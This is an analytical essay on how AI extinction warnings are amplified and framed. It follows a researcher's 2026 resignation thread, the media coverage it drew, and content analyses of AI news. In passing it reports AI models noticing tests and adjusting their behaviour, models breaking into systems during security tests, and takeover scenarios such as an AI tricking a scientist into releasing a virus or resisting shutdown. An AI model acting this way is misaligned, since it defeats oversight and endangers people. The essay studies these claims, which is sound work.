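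## How a warning is amplified

The cautious paper by Chan and colleagues appeared in September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had just left Anthropic, posted seven short messages on the social network X that collected about 170 million views. They contained far less argument than the paper, so the amount of reasoning in a warning evidently doesn't determine how many people it reaches. Amplification, the process by which people, platforms and news outlets increase a message's reach or change its force, matters much more.

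### From a signal to its effects

The standard account of amplification comes from *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which examines why some risks that experts consider minor cause enormous public concern. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The radiation will probably kill nobody, but the accident devastated the company that owned the plant and brought stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. The reverse, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation, also happens. The public took little interest in indoor radon or in driving without seat belts, although the dangers of both were well documented.

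Their account begins with a signal, which is any piece of information about a risk, such as an accident, a measurement or a scientist's statement. People and institutions, which Kasperson and colleagues call "stations", then relay it. Stations include scientists, news media, campaign groups, public agencies and circles of friends. The people in each station notice some signals and ignore others, interpret the ones they notice, and pass on a new message that may leave out parts of the original and add new ones.

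A message can contain facts, inferences, value judgements and symbols. In a message about a polluting factory, the fact might be that it emits so many milligrams a day, the inference that this threatens people's health, the value judgement that it exceeds what the law allows, and the symbol "big business". Kasperson and colleagues suspect that adding or deleting symbols is the most powerful way to change a message's force. They also write that a prestigious source can, at least for a while, make up for trivial facts. The argument behind an AI warning is nearly all inference, so people who pass the warning on can easily leave out the argument and mention only that the person who gave it won a Nobel Prize or resigned.

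Heavy coverage can itself raise concern, even when it is balanced, because reassuring claims may not cancel out frightening ones. Dramatic coverage makes a danger easier to remember. Disputes among experts tend to make people doubt that anyone understands it.

People then fall back on rules of thumb, political groups take up the issue, and a place or technology may acquire a stigma. People also ask what an event suggests about the future. A train wreck that kills many passengers may cause little stir because people understand trains, while a small reactor accident can cause great public concern because it suggests that worse may follow. Kasperson and colleagues list events that send strong signals of this kind, including an official resigning "in conscience", which people take to mean that the managers are concealing the risks and cannot be trusted.

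The effects of these responses spread beyond the original hazard. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than a quarter. The news also covers lost sales, protests and new laws, and this coverage can start the process again.

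Kasperson and colleagues called this "a fledgling conceptual framework", and it is more useful for identifying where amplification might occur than for predicting which risks will cause alarm. The part about relays has some experimental support. In an experiment by Moussaïd and others, cited by Jagiello and Hills (2018), people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain and amplified the risk as they did so.

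Calling a warning "amplified" doesn't mean it is exaggerated. Kasperson and colleagues go further and deny that there is any "true" risk apart from how society experiences it. That view is reasonable for Three Mile Island, where most of the harm came from people's reaction to the accident. It is much less reasonable for extinction, because whether AI would kill everyone is a question of fact.

### Experts and disasters on Twitter, 2007 to 2018

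Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence*, applied the framework to AI. They used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when and how users began to associate AI with risk. They found that the risk users had in mind was mostly existential, and that this image became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. Musk's remark about the demon and Hawking's BBC interview both date from that quarter. Neri and Cozman attribute the image to experts who took public positions, and conclude that experts, not actual disasters, had been "the real movers" of how people perceived the risk.

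The timing is consistent with amplification, but it doesn't show who influenced whom. Neri and Cozman acknowledge that showing this would require reconstructing the network through which the perception of risk spread. Twitter users are also not a representative sample of the public. And experts had little competition from actual disasters in shaping that perception, since no AI system had caused anything like the catastrophe in the warnings.

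It is also loose to call Hawking, a physicist, and Musk, a company head, "experts" on AI. Their fame may have mattered more than their knowledge of the subject. Still, the study makes it harder to blame those who relayed the warnings for everything missing from the public's picture of AI risk, because Musk's remark contained no argument and Hawking's interview contained two premises.

### What Coxon argued and what he asserted

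Coxon, a British mathematician, had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then, for about four months, at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage at which a model acquires its basic abilities from huge amounts of text, images and code. Coxon posted his thread on the evening of 8 September 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes it at length.

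In his first post, he announced his resignation and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", but gave no reasons. In the next, he predicted superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". His only support was that everyone had seen progress in each of these areas and that it was not slowing. This extrapolation is thin, but it is a reason to accept the premise about ability.

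In the sentence that became famous, Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that they think it could happen before the decade is out. He was testifying to what his colleagues would say if they spoke freely. As support, he said that executives and senior researchers who sound sensible in the press had expressed fear in private.

Coxon's best argument addresses an obvious objection, which is that people who believed AI was dangerous would stop building it. He replied that many at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he wrote, but they think nobody else will act responsibly and so feel they must get there first. This explains how sincere people at Anthropic could carry on, but his point about OpenAI is hard to reconcile with his claim that the people building AI earnestly believe in the danger.

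He also argued for slowing down. He said people should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better course before they try to solve alignment in a hurry. He thought there might be a better one, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American laboratories more feasible. He added that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. His reasoning is sound if the danger is real.

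Coxon never explained why a superintelligent system would kill anyone. He came closest when he asked laboratory researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". That hints at the premise that nobody can verify a system's goals, but he didn't say why those goals might set a system against people. Readers who already knew the loss-of-control argument could fill the gap without noticing it. Other readers got a frightening conclusion without the reasoning behind it, along with a good explanation of why people who believe it keep building AI.

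### How the thread spread

Coxon told CNN that he had drafted the thread beforehand, revised it several times with a friend and hoped it would go a little viral, according to *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* ("Now everybody knows him"), an article in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung. He said he had asked about ten people to share it. He had also spoken to the Wall Street Journal, which published an exclusive story at 7:46 p.m. Eastern time, 18 minutes before the thread went up, according to a timeline in *Follow the Power* by the newsletter writer amuse.

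People who work on AI risk were the first to share Coxon's thread. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) names three who reposted it within 15 minutes: Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027". Because they shared the thread itself, all of Coxon's reasons came with it. They and many of their followers also knew the premises he had left out.

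Those premises were missing from the comments of strangers who shared the thread. In a report on the reaction to Coxon's resignation, the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber collected comments from well-known people who had shared it. The investor Bill Ackman called it alarming, and the commentator Krystal Ball described it as one more grave warning from an industry insider. The writer Alex Berenson thought no economic gain was worth such a gamble. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wrote that people were running bigger risks than most of them realised. These comments endorse the warning, and Berenson's adds a value judgement, but none includes a reason to think the danger exists.

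Some laboratory staff gave reasons in their replies. According to amuse's timeline, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied after 83 minutes. He confirmed that he and his colleagues believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above one in ten within a decade. He also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He considered the risk from present models low, but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He thus supplied a premise that Coxon had only hinted at, and a condition for the danger. The next morning, Stanciuc (2026) mentioned the lack of a plan in the summary of her report, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

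The news site Zeteo gathered statements from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon and Hubinger. One reader still had to guess how AI would kill people. "Where's the specifics?" the reader asked, wondering whether it would cut off their water and electricity or send robot police.

Reports of the first day's total range from 90 million to 123 million views, and *I Agree With Jacob*, a post on a software developer's blog (paddo, 2026), gives 169 million by 13 September. X adds a view each time it displays a post to somebody, so one person can be counted several times without reading it. X also counts each post in a thread separately, and the widely reported figure is probably for the first post, which does not mention extinction. Kleine Zeitung nevertheless wrote that 171 million people had read the message. It also reported that Coxon had gained nearly 300,000 followers, about one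 for every 570 views, though many people read a thread without following its author.

By Wednesday evening Coxon was on television. He told CNN that what present models can do scared him less than the use of AI to "make itself more intelligent", as Zeteo reported. The celebrity news site TMZ left this idea, recursive self-improvement, out of its summary. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) told readers that they need not worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". On CBS News, Coxon himself reduced the argument to a system's ability, leaving out why it would want to kill people. He said that a super-advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us", according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

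Coxon gave better reasons to Axios. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports him saying that models now recognise when somebody is testing them and take it into account. If so, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, which supports the premise that nobody can verify a system's goals. He also mentioned recent cyber incidents, and pressure to move fast that might lead teams to skip oversight steps. By the time that report appeared, his thread, which didn't mention the point about testing, had passed 115 million views.

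Coxon also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. Yet the headline of the same report calls him a whistleblower, as both his supporters and his critics did. He rejects the word, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, because he revealed no secrets and only said in public what researchers say in private. The label is an example of a symbol that relays attach to a message. It suggests that managers are hiding specific wrongdoing, which is close to what Kasperson and colleagues expected people to infer from a resignation in conscience.

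According to paddo, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called on companies to jointly slow the development of the most capable models. He wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and warned that autonomous systems might within months gain abilities that make them hard to control. The Indian news agency ANI listed three proposals: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk expressed support.

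Coxon's argument for coordination therefore reached the heads of the industry largely intact, along with two of the reasons for urgency. The argument spreads easily because people can accept it without a view on how AI would kill anyone. They only need to think that the systems may become hard to control and that no company will slow down alone. Amodei didn't propose to stop building, which fits Coxon's description of people who think they have to stay in the race.

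Politicians took up the conclusion more readily than the reasons. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing on the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". Nate Soares was in Washington to meet one member of Congress, and about six came through the room, according to an interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. They asked basic questions such as "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" People ask those questions once they have accepted the conclusion. Soares's account doesn't mention anyone asking how the harm would happen, though someone may have.

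Others played down the warnings. President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued against a broad slowdown.

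The warning may also have had a ripple effect like the one that hit the cheesemakers. Altman told Fortune that it would be inadvisable for OpenAI to sell shares to the public in 2026, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety. In its headline, the Israeli business daily Globes credited a 27-year-old's tweet with postponing a trillion-dollar flotation, but its article acknowledged that Coxon might only have prompted OpenAI to announce a delay it had already planned.

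### Why it went so far

Coxon's status as an insider who had resigned on principle must have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024 and complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. He was much more senior than Coxon, but according to paddo, Coxon's thread had 28 times as many views as his.

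In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that the public had become more receptive to warnings in the intervening two years, because of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in mathematics. In the same week as the resignation, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. This fits Kasperson and colleagues' view that small accidents in a technology few people understand can make a later warning seem much more plausible.

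Recent incidents explain well why this happened in 2026 and not in 2024, but they don't explain why "Pacing the Frontier" drew less attention in July. More than a thousand laboratory employees signed it within days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, so it also had recent incidents and insiders behind it, but it didn't include the words "kill us all".

That supports Lambert's other explanation, that fear sells because it is "the simplest story". But a frightening message does not necessarily move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and to children did best. The test took place before the incidents of 2026, and it did not measure what gets people's attention. Warnings about extinction could easily get attention and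 still be poor at moving people to act.

Coxon's colleagues probably did a lot to keep the story going by agreeing with him. Most warnings about the future can't be checked for years, but Coxon's famous sentence was about what his colleagues believed, and a senior one confirmed it within an hour and a half. Mowshowitz calls what followed a preference cascade, in which people who had kept an opinion to themselves see others express it, find it less risky to speak, and join in. The replies were good evidence that Coxon had described his colleagues' beliefs correctly, but they only added testimony for the claim many readers took from his sentence, that AI really could kill everyone. Replying was also voluntary, and researchers who thought the whole thing silly had less reason to do it. Lambert believes that a substantial group of laboratory employees share Coxon's views, but isn't sure that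 they are a majority.

An existing network of advocates gave the thread a fast start. Kokotajlo shared it with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes, and Joe Rogan's popular podcast released an episode with him as a guest the same day. But even if all his followers had seen the thread, they would have accounted for only about one in 1,800 of the first day's 90 million views. Most of the audience must have come from later shares.

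Early shares may matter mainly because X's ranking system shows posts widely when people respond to them quickly. Kleine Zeitung considers Coxon's pointed phrasing perfectly prepared for this system. This explanation is plausible but very hard to check from outside, because only X knows how often its system showed the thread to people who followed nobody involved. According to amuse, Musk, who owns X, could not remember a new and nearly unused account ever getting such a response.

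Nobody can measure the effect of each cause separately from a single case. The comparisons with Leike and the July letter suggest that the warning's reach depended on three things together: incidents that had made the public receptive, a blunt sentence about death, and colleagues who immediately said it was true. The advocates and the ranking system could then amplify a message that people already wanted to share.

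### The charge that it was coordinated

Many of Coxon's critics instead said the resignation was part of a campaign. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued on a podcast that an advocacy network, not strangers' curiosity, had brought the message to the public. He later spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good possible with money and time, and many of its members and donors prioritize AI risk. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the charge at greatest length. It alleges that people in the movement ran a premeditated effort to win support for a government-imposed slowdown, using the July letter, the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation.

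The evidence consists mostly of connections between people and funders. In 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz, who funds work on AI risk. An employee of another Moskovitz organisation was the fourteenth person to share the thread. The investor Jaan Tallinn, whose philanthropic fund supports both Encode AI and Kokotajlo's organisation, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Critics infer that the warnings serve Anthropic by encouraging rules that would hamper its competitors. But amuse, who defends Sacks's argument, concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Accusing Anthropic of gambling with people's lives also seems unlikely to promote the company.

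Coxon says he decided to leave on his own, then sought advice from friends and people in the AI safety community. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked him on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", he replied, "Not at all." He told the Washington Post, more narrowly, that he had not worked with any organisations to promote the announcement before he posted it.

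Later in September, Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon. The publication had obtained a 9 September email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview, and it cited two people with direct knowledge of the arrangement. The firm represents Yudkowsky, and according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, its clients have also included Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on extinction. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' requests for comment.

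The email is dated the day after the thread, so it doesn't contradict what Coxon told the Post. But his answer on Fox, "not at all", was wrong on any ordinary reading of the question, even leaving aside the communications firm, because a friend had helped him revise the text, a newspaper had the story in advance and about ten people had agreed to share it. The law professor and blogger Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, also questions the narrower denial, pointing out how much it depends on the words "work", "organizations" and "before". Her title is Coxon's own reply to the suspicion that he was a plant. One of her readers remarked that a person can sincerely believe something and still take part in a campaign.

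Lambert calls what happened "opportunistic media coordination", which seems about right. Coxon and people who agreed with him planned an announcement, as campaigners and companies do every week, and nobody involved seems to have expected what followed. Obsolete, a newsletter by a journalist who covers the AI industry, argues that no fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the industry would have a much better image. The industry's supporters have tried paid promotion. Agencies working for Build American AI, a group tied to a political fund that the AI industry supports, offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI.

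## What news reports keep and leave out

Many people heard of Coxon's warning from a news report and never read his thread. Reporters and editors had already decided which event to report, whom to quote, what to put in the headline, how much space to give the story and which critic to include. Researchers call the result framing, which means selecting and stressing some aspects of a subject so that people understand it in a particular way. A journalist can make each of these decisions sensibly, without meaning to hide anything, and still leave out most of the argument.

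### How a newsroom turns a warning into a report

Journalists mostly report events. The loss-of-control argument has changed little in ten years, so on most days it isn't news, but a resignation is. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, describe the AI debate as largely "event-driven". No election or parliamentary vote sets its timetable, so events trigger the coverage, and journalists have more say than usual over what the debate is about.

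Reports on an event also cover who reacted and how strongly, which takes up space that could have gone to reasons. On 9 September 2026 Axios published two articles about the same warnings. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) opens with an online panic and odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) asks "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" and answers that experts worry about two broad paths. This is a reasonable way for a news site to divide the material, but anyone who read only the opening of the first article got the odds without the reasons.

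The tone of a report varies with its sources. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of those that cited nobody with such a stake. Articles that cited former company employees, a group that now includes Coxon, stressed costs more often than benefits. This doesn't prove that sources set the tone, because a reporter who is already writing a critical article will look for critics.

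Reporters also tend to rely on the same people. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of thirty years of British and American coverage in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the space. A famous scientist's opinion fits in one sentence and needs no explanation, so a reporter in a hurry has a good reason to print it without the reasoning behind it.

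Articles with very similar text can have quite different headlines. On 23 September, the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times published articles with nearly identical openings. Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios That Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026) credits the scenarios to researchers. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) leaves the researchers out of the headline and adds a list of nuclear war, bioweapons and a runaway internet. Someone who saw only the Los Angeles Times headline would learn more about how a disaster might happen but less about who was making the claim.

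A headline can also shape what readers think a warning lacks. In the rest of the headline to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon fails to answer "the most essential question: What are we supposed to do about it?" Coxon had suggested agreements between American laboratories and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models, though little that an ordinary reader could do. Calling what to do the most essential question is also odd, because nobody can judge whether a ban is sensible without first knowing how the harm would happen.

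Five premises and the objections to them don't fit into a few minutes of radio. In September 2025 the American broadcaster NPR got around this by adding links to the web page for its report, Kaste (2025), *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. The page gives the conclusion in a sentence or two, then links to a longer programme on the arguments for and against. It also has a reading list for "the truly curious", with a short version of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, a rebuttal, a timeline of an AI takeover and research on deceptive AI. Listeners who want the argument can find it there, though probably few go that far.

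Finally, reporters usually add a critic. This tells readers who disagrees, but not always why. In the Los Angeles Times, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on a risk council at OpenAI, says that the arguments "just don't really hold water" and calls them "sci-fi". He adds that they help laboratories to recruit. A reader learns that an informed person disagrees strongly, but not which premise he rejects. (He may well have told the reporter.)

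Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes a more useful critic. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, explains why making a deadly virus is much harder than designing one. His quotation is about as long as Guerrero-Saade's, and a reader could check it with another biologist.

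### What the content analyses counted

A few examples can't show what is typical. Several teams have studied news about AI using content analysis, in which researchers code a body of texts by fixed rules and count what they contain.

Ryazanov and colleagues compared the six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, with the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular English-language news sites that charge no subscription, among them the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. In these articles they found 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and they had software label the "semantic frames" in each one. A semantic frame is a stock situation with roles to fill. The word "warning", for example, evokes a situation in which a speaker warns about a topic. (This is a narrower meaning of "frame" than the one in "framing".)

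After the launch, the sites in the sample published 842 articles a month, up from 132. The warning frame's share of all frames roughly tripled, while the share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose less, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Two coders then read 400 sentences with such frames, half from each period, and judged AI's role in each. One coder found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other coder's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent.

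Ryazanov and colleagues also counted the sentences that described a very broad or unspecified threat from AI. By the first half of 2023, the share of such sentences among all sentences about danger in the sample had roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent according to one coder and from 16 to 30.5 percent according to the other. These sentences do not adequately answer even the first of the five questions, what is claimed.

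The doubling may overstate the problem. The coders judged single sentences, so a report that mentioned "the dangers of AI" and explained them in the next sentence could still have counted as unspecific. The later months also included the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, and some of the vagueness may have come from the people journalists were quoting. Ryazanov and colleagues also attribute much of the darker tone to specific worries, such as email fraud and pupils cheating in exams.

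Zai and colleagues had eleven trained coders read articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers, one quality paper and one tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The coders found an interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles. They assigned each interpretation to one of six frames, such as progress or economic consequences, and recorded who was speaking and, for some frames, whether the position was favourable.

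Journalists supplied 62.6 percent of the interpretations in their own words. People from business supplied 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent. If the same is true of reports about warnings, it is often up to the journalist to include a missing step in the argument, whatever the scientist said. The "boon and bane" frame ranges from AI as a gateway to heaven to AI as the end of humanity, and its negative side is the closest match to an extinction warning. Scientists often used this frame, but mostly its hopeful side. Citizens, campaign groups and experts from outside science leaned more toward the apocalyptic side.

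*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives the best estimate of how much AI coverage is about extinction. The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 that reported negative effects. Half of those covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and a third covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risks, including loss of control, appeared in 7.2 percent of the articles on negative effects, or less than 3 percent of all the articles collected.

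The 7.2 percent is approximate because GPT-4o's labels matched the human coders' only moderately well, with a score of 0.60 where 1 would be perfect. It did identify at least 70 percent of the statements that people had labelled existential. Outlets on the political right reported existential risks in 9.1 percent of articles, compared with 6.8 percent for outlets on the left.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, looks more closely at politics, using the same news database and months but only six countries. GPT-4o sorted the harms in 12,385 articles into seven categories, and agreed with human coders much better this time, scoring 0.90. One category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in 20 percent of the American articles. In left-leaning outlets, coverage in this category tended to describe AI as unreliable, for example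 by calling ChatGPT's guardrails crude and easily broken, while in right-leaning outlets it tended to be about extinction or the loss of control over civilisation. A count of articles about "AI safety" may therefore be almost useless for estimating how many readers saw the extinction warning.

### Whether the coverage is alarmist

Researchers disagree about whether journalists exaggerate. Ryazanov and colleagues write that the coverage in their sample shifted from "seemingly balanced to much more alarmist". Vicsek and colleagues found little exaggeration of any kind. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of their 208 articles and costs in 37 percent. The cost journalists mentioned most was that AI didn't work well. Grand promises were rare, and less common than complaints that AI had failed to live up to earlier ones. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word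 "superintelligence" hardly appeared.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they too reject the idea that journalists simply hyped AI. They found that the newspapers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as unknown, which they call "open-ended technological inevitability". All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. Magalhães complains that journalists who present AI as inevitable have served the interests of big technology companies.

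Treating AI as inevitable also obscures the reasoning in a warning. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is conditional, and most people who say it want nobody to build it. A reader who assumes that someone will build it takes the warning as a prediction that everyone will die.

*AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, describes hype as a pervasive system rooted in journalism's own norms, in digital media and their algorithms, and in the promises of the technology elite.

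Much of the disagreement comes from differences in dates, sources and definitions. Vicsek and colleagues' data ends in June 2022 and Zai and colleagues' in November 2022, so neither study includes coverage after ChatGPT's release. Vicsek and colleagues chose three elite newspapers, while Ryazanov and colleagues excluded sites that require a subscription. Vicsek and colleagues count only extravagant hopes as hype, while other researchers also count extravagant fears, so a newspaper full of dire predictions could score low on hype under the first definition and high under the second.

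Results also depend on the method of counting. Zai and colleagues had both human coders and software analyse their articles. Within the progress and economic frames, the coders found mostly favourable positions, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. The software also attributed 32.8 percent of the voices to politicians, about ten times the coders' figure, partly because it counted people who were only written about. Zai and colleagues trust the coders more because the software misses context. A finding that AI coverage is alarmist may therefore depend on whether a person or a program judged the tone.

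Allowing for these differences, the studies are fairly consistent. News about AI became more negative after ChatGPT's launch, largely because of fraud, cheating and other everyday harms, and extinction remained a small part of the coverage until at least October 2024. However, Vicsek and colleagues mention a preprint that found positive coverage was still dominant after the launch. None of the studies covers September 2026, when extinction suddenly made headlines, so their percentages may no longer hold.

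Published counts provide good evidence about which dangers journalists mention, but hardly any about how often they explain those dangers. Ryazanov and colleagues recorded situations within sentences, Zai and colleagues recorded frames, positions and speakers, Allaham and colleagues recorded harms, and Vicsek and colleagues recorded costs, benefits and rhetoric. None of the teams that published counts says it coded the steps of an argument. They would all give much the same code to an article that says AI might exterminate us and one that explains why a system might resist being switched off.

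### Three reports from September 2026

The table below applies the five questions to the first few hundred words of three reports, one from the Los Angeles Times, one from Scripps News, and *How would AI actually kill all humans?* from Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Three reports are too few to represent news coverage in general, so the table is only an illustration. Another reader might judge some of the answers differently.

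| Question | Los Angeles Times | Scripps News | Information Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is claimed? | AI could wipe out humanity | AI could kill every person | AI could kill every person |
| By what steps? | AI sets off a nuclear war; people use AI to make a pathogen; AI acts without authorisation | AI tricks someone into making and releasing a virus, or makes one in an automated laboratory | AI pursues a badly specified goal, makes a bioweapon, or does something nobody can foresee |
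| Under which conditions, and by when? | For nuclear war, AI must join the chain of decisions or break into it; no date | A system much smarter than today's; within ten years | Superintelligence, "perhaps some distance away"; Coxon's date is the end of the decade |
| How sure is the speaker, and why? | No probability | Above 10 percent (Hubinger); "the most likely outcome" (Soares); no basis for either | Above 10 percent (Hubinger), with no basis; the author ranks the scenarios |
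| Who disagrees, and why? | Guerrero-Saade, who calls it sci-fi; researchers at RAND, because of safeguards on nuclear weapons | Xing, because pathogens are hard to make; Heidy Khlaaf, because the claims need to be testable | The author, because intelligence is not the same as power |

These reports contain much more reasoning than a typical headline or short quotation, which is expected because all three are explainers. They do worst on the fourth row. Two of them include a probability, but neither gives the reasoning behind it in its opening.

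The second row mostly covers how a system could cause harm, so it looks stronger than it is. When Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project describes to Scripps News how a system might trick somebody into releasing a virus, he adds the condition that the system "wanted to do this". Three of the five premises in the loss-of-control argument concern why it would want to, but the opening of the Scripps News report doesn't go into that. Information Age does give a reason, through Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a system ordered to make paperclips pursues that badly specified goal by turning all available matter, including people, into more of them.

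The Indian magazine Business Today kept even more of the motive in its account of an MIT Technology Review analysis. It explained the instrumental convergence thesis in a few plain sentences, using the example of a system that resists being switched off. Lack of space is therefore a poor reason to leave the thesis out of a long explainer.

### How exactly would it kill us?

According to the Los Angeles Times, Coxon admitted on X that he needed to get better at explaining how everyone would die, and that he found specific scenarios "very difficult to convey". The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?* had earlier reported a complaint that warnings at the time were vague about how an apocalypse could happen. Scripps News asked how software could kill 8.3 billion flesh-and-blood people in a decade.

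The Los Angeles Times cites a 2025 report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because the systems that control them have strict safeguards. The safeguards might fail if militaries used AI in their decisions about nuclear weapons, or if an AI gained unauthorised access to those systems.

The Los Angeles Times describes the obstacles to starting a nuclear war but omits RAND researchers' doubt that such a war would kill everyone, which matters more for extinction. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, wrote in Scientific American that his team ignored whether AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. They considered nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and counted only the complete end of the species as extinction. They concluded that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, though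 not completely out of the question, and they did not think it could do so with nuclear weapons.

Most people who describe a specific way AI could cause a catastrophe now describe a plague. Larsen points out that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much smarter system might trick a scientist into building and releasing a virus. Soares thinks a self-improving AI may not need human help, because it could create its own life forms in an autonomous biological laboratory.

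Xing objects that biology doesn't work like software. He compares it to Lego without instructions, where nobody can throw the pieces on the floor and expect a model to appear. The sequence, the temperature and the order of assembly all have to be right, and if one piece is misplaced, the whole thing collapses. Otherwise, he says, designing drugs would be easy. Scripps News adds that an AI would also have to seize a laboratory or assemble the equipment for one, and that manufacturing and spreading the virus would be delicate work.

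Information Age describes an experiment that weakens the point about equipment. Researchers at Stanford University used an AI model of genetic sequences to design 16 new viruses, sent the sequences to a mail-order laboratory and received the viruses in test tubes. The experiment cost a couple of hundred thousand dollars at most. But making a virus that spreads among people would be much harder, and making one that leaves no survivors would be harder still.

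Xing is probably right about today's systems and the people who use them. Whether he is right about a superintelligence depends on why biology is hard. A much better mind might overcome the difficulty if it comes from scientists' poor understanding of cells. But if nobody can know what a molecule will do without many slow experiments, a better mind would still have to run them, and people would have more time to notice. The two sides could discuss this question with evidence, but the quotations in the report don't address it.

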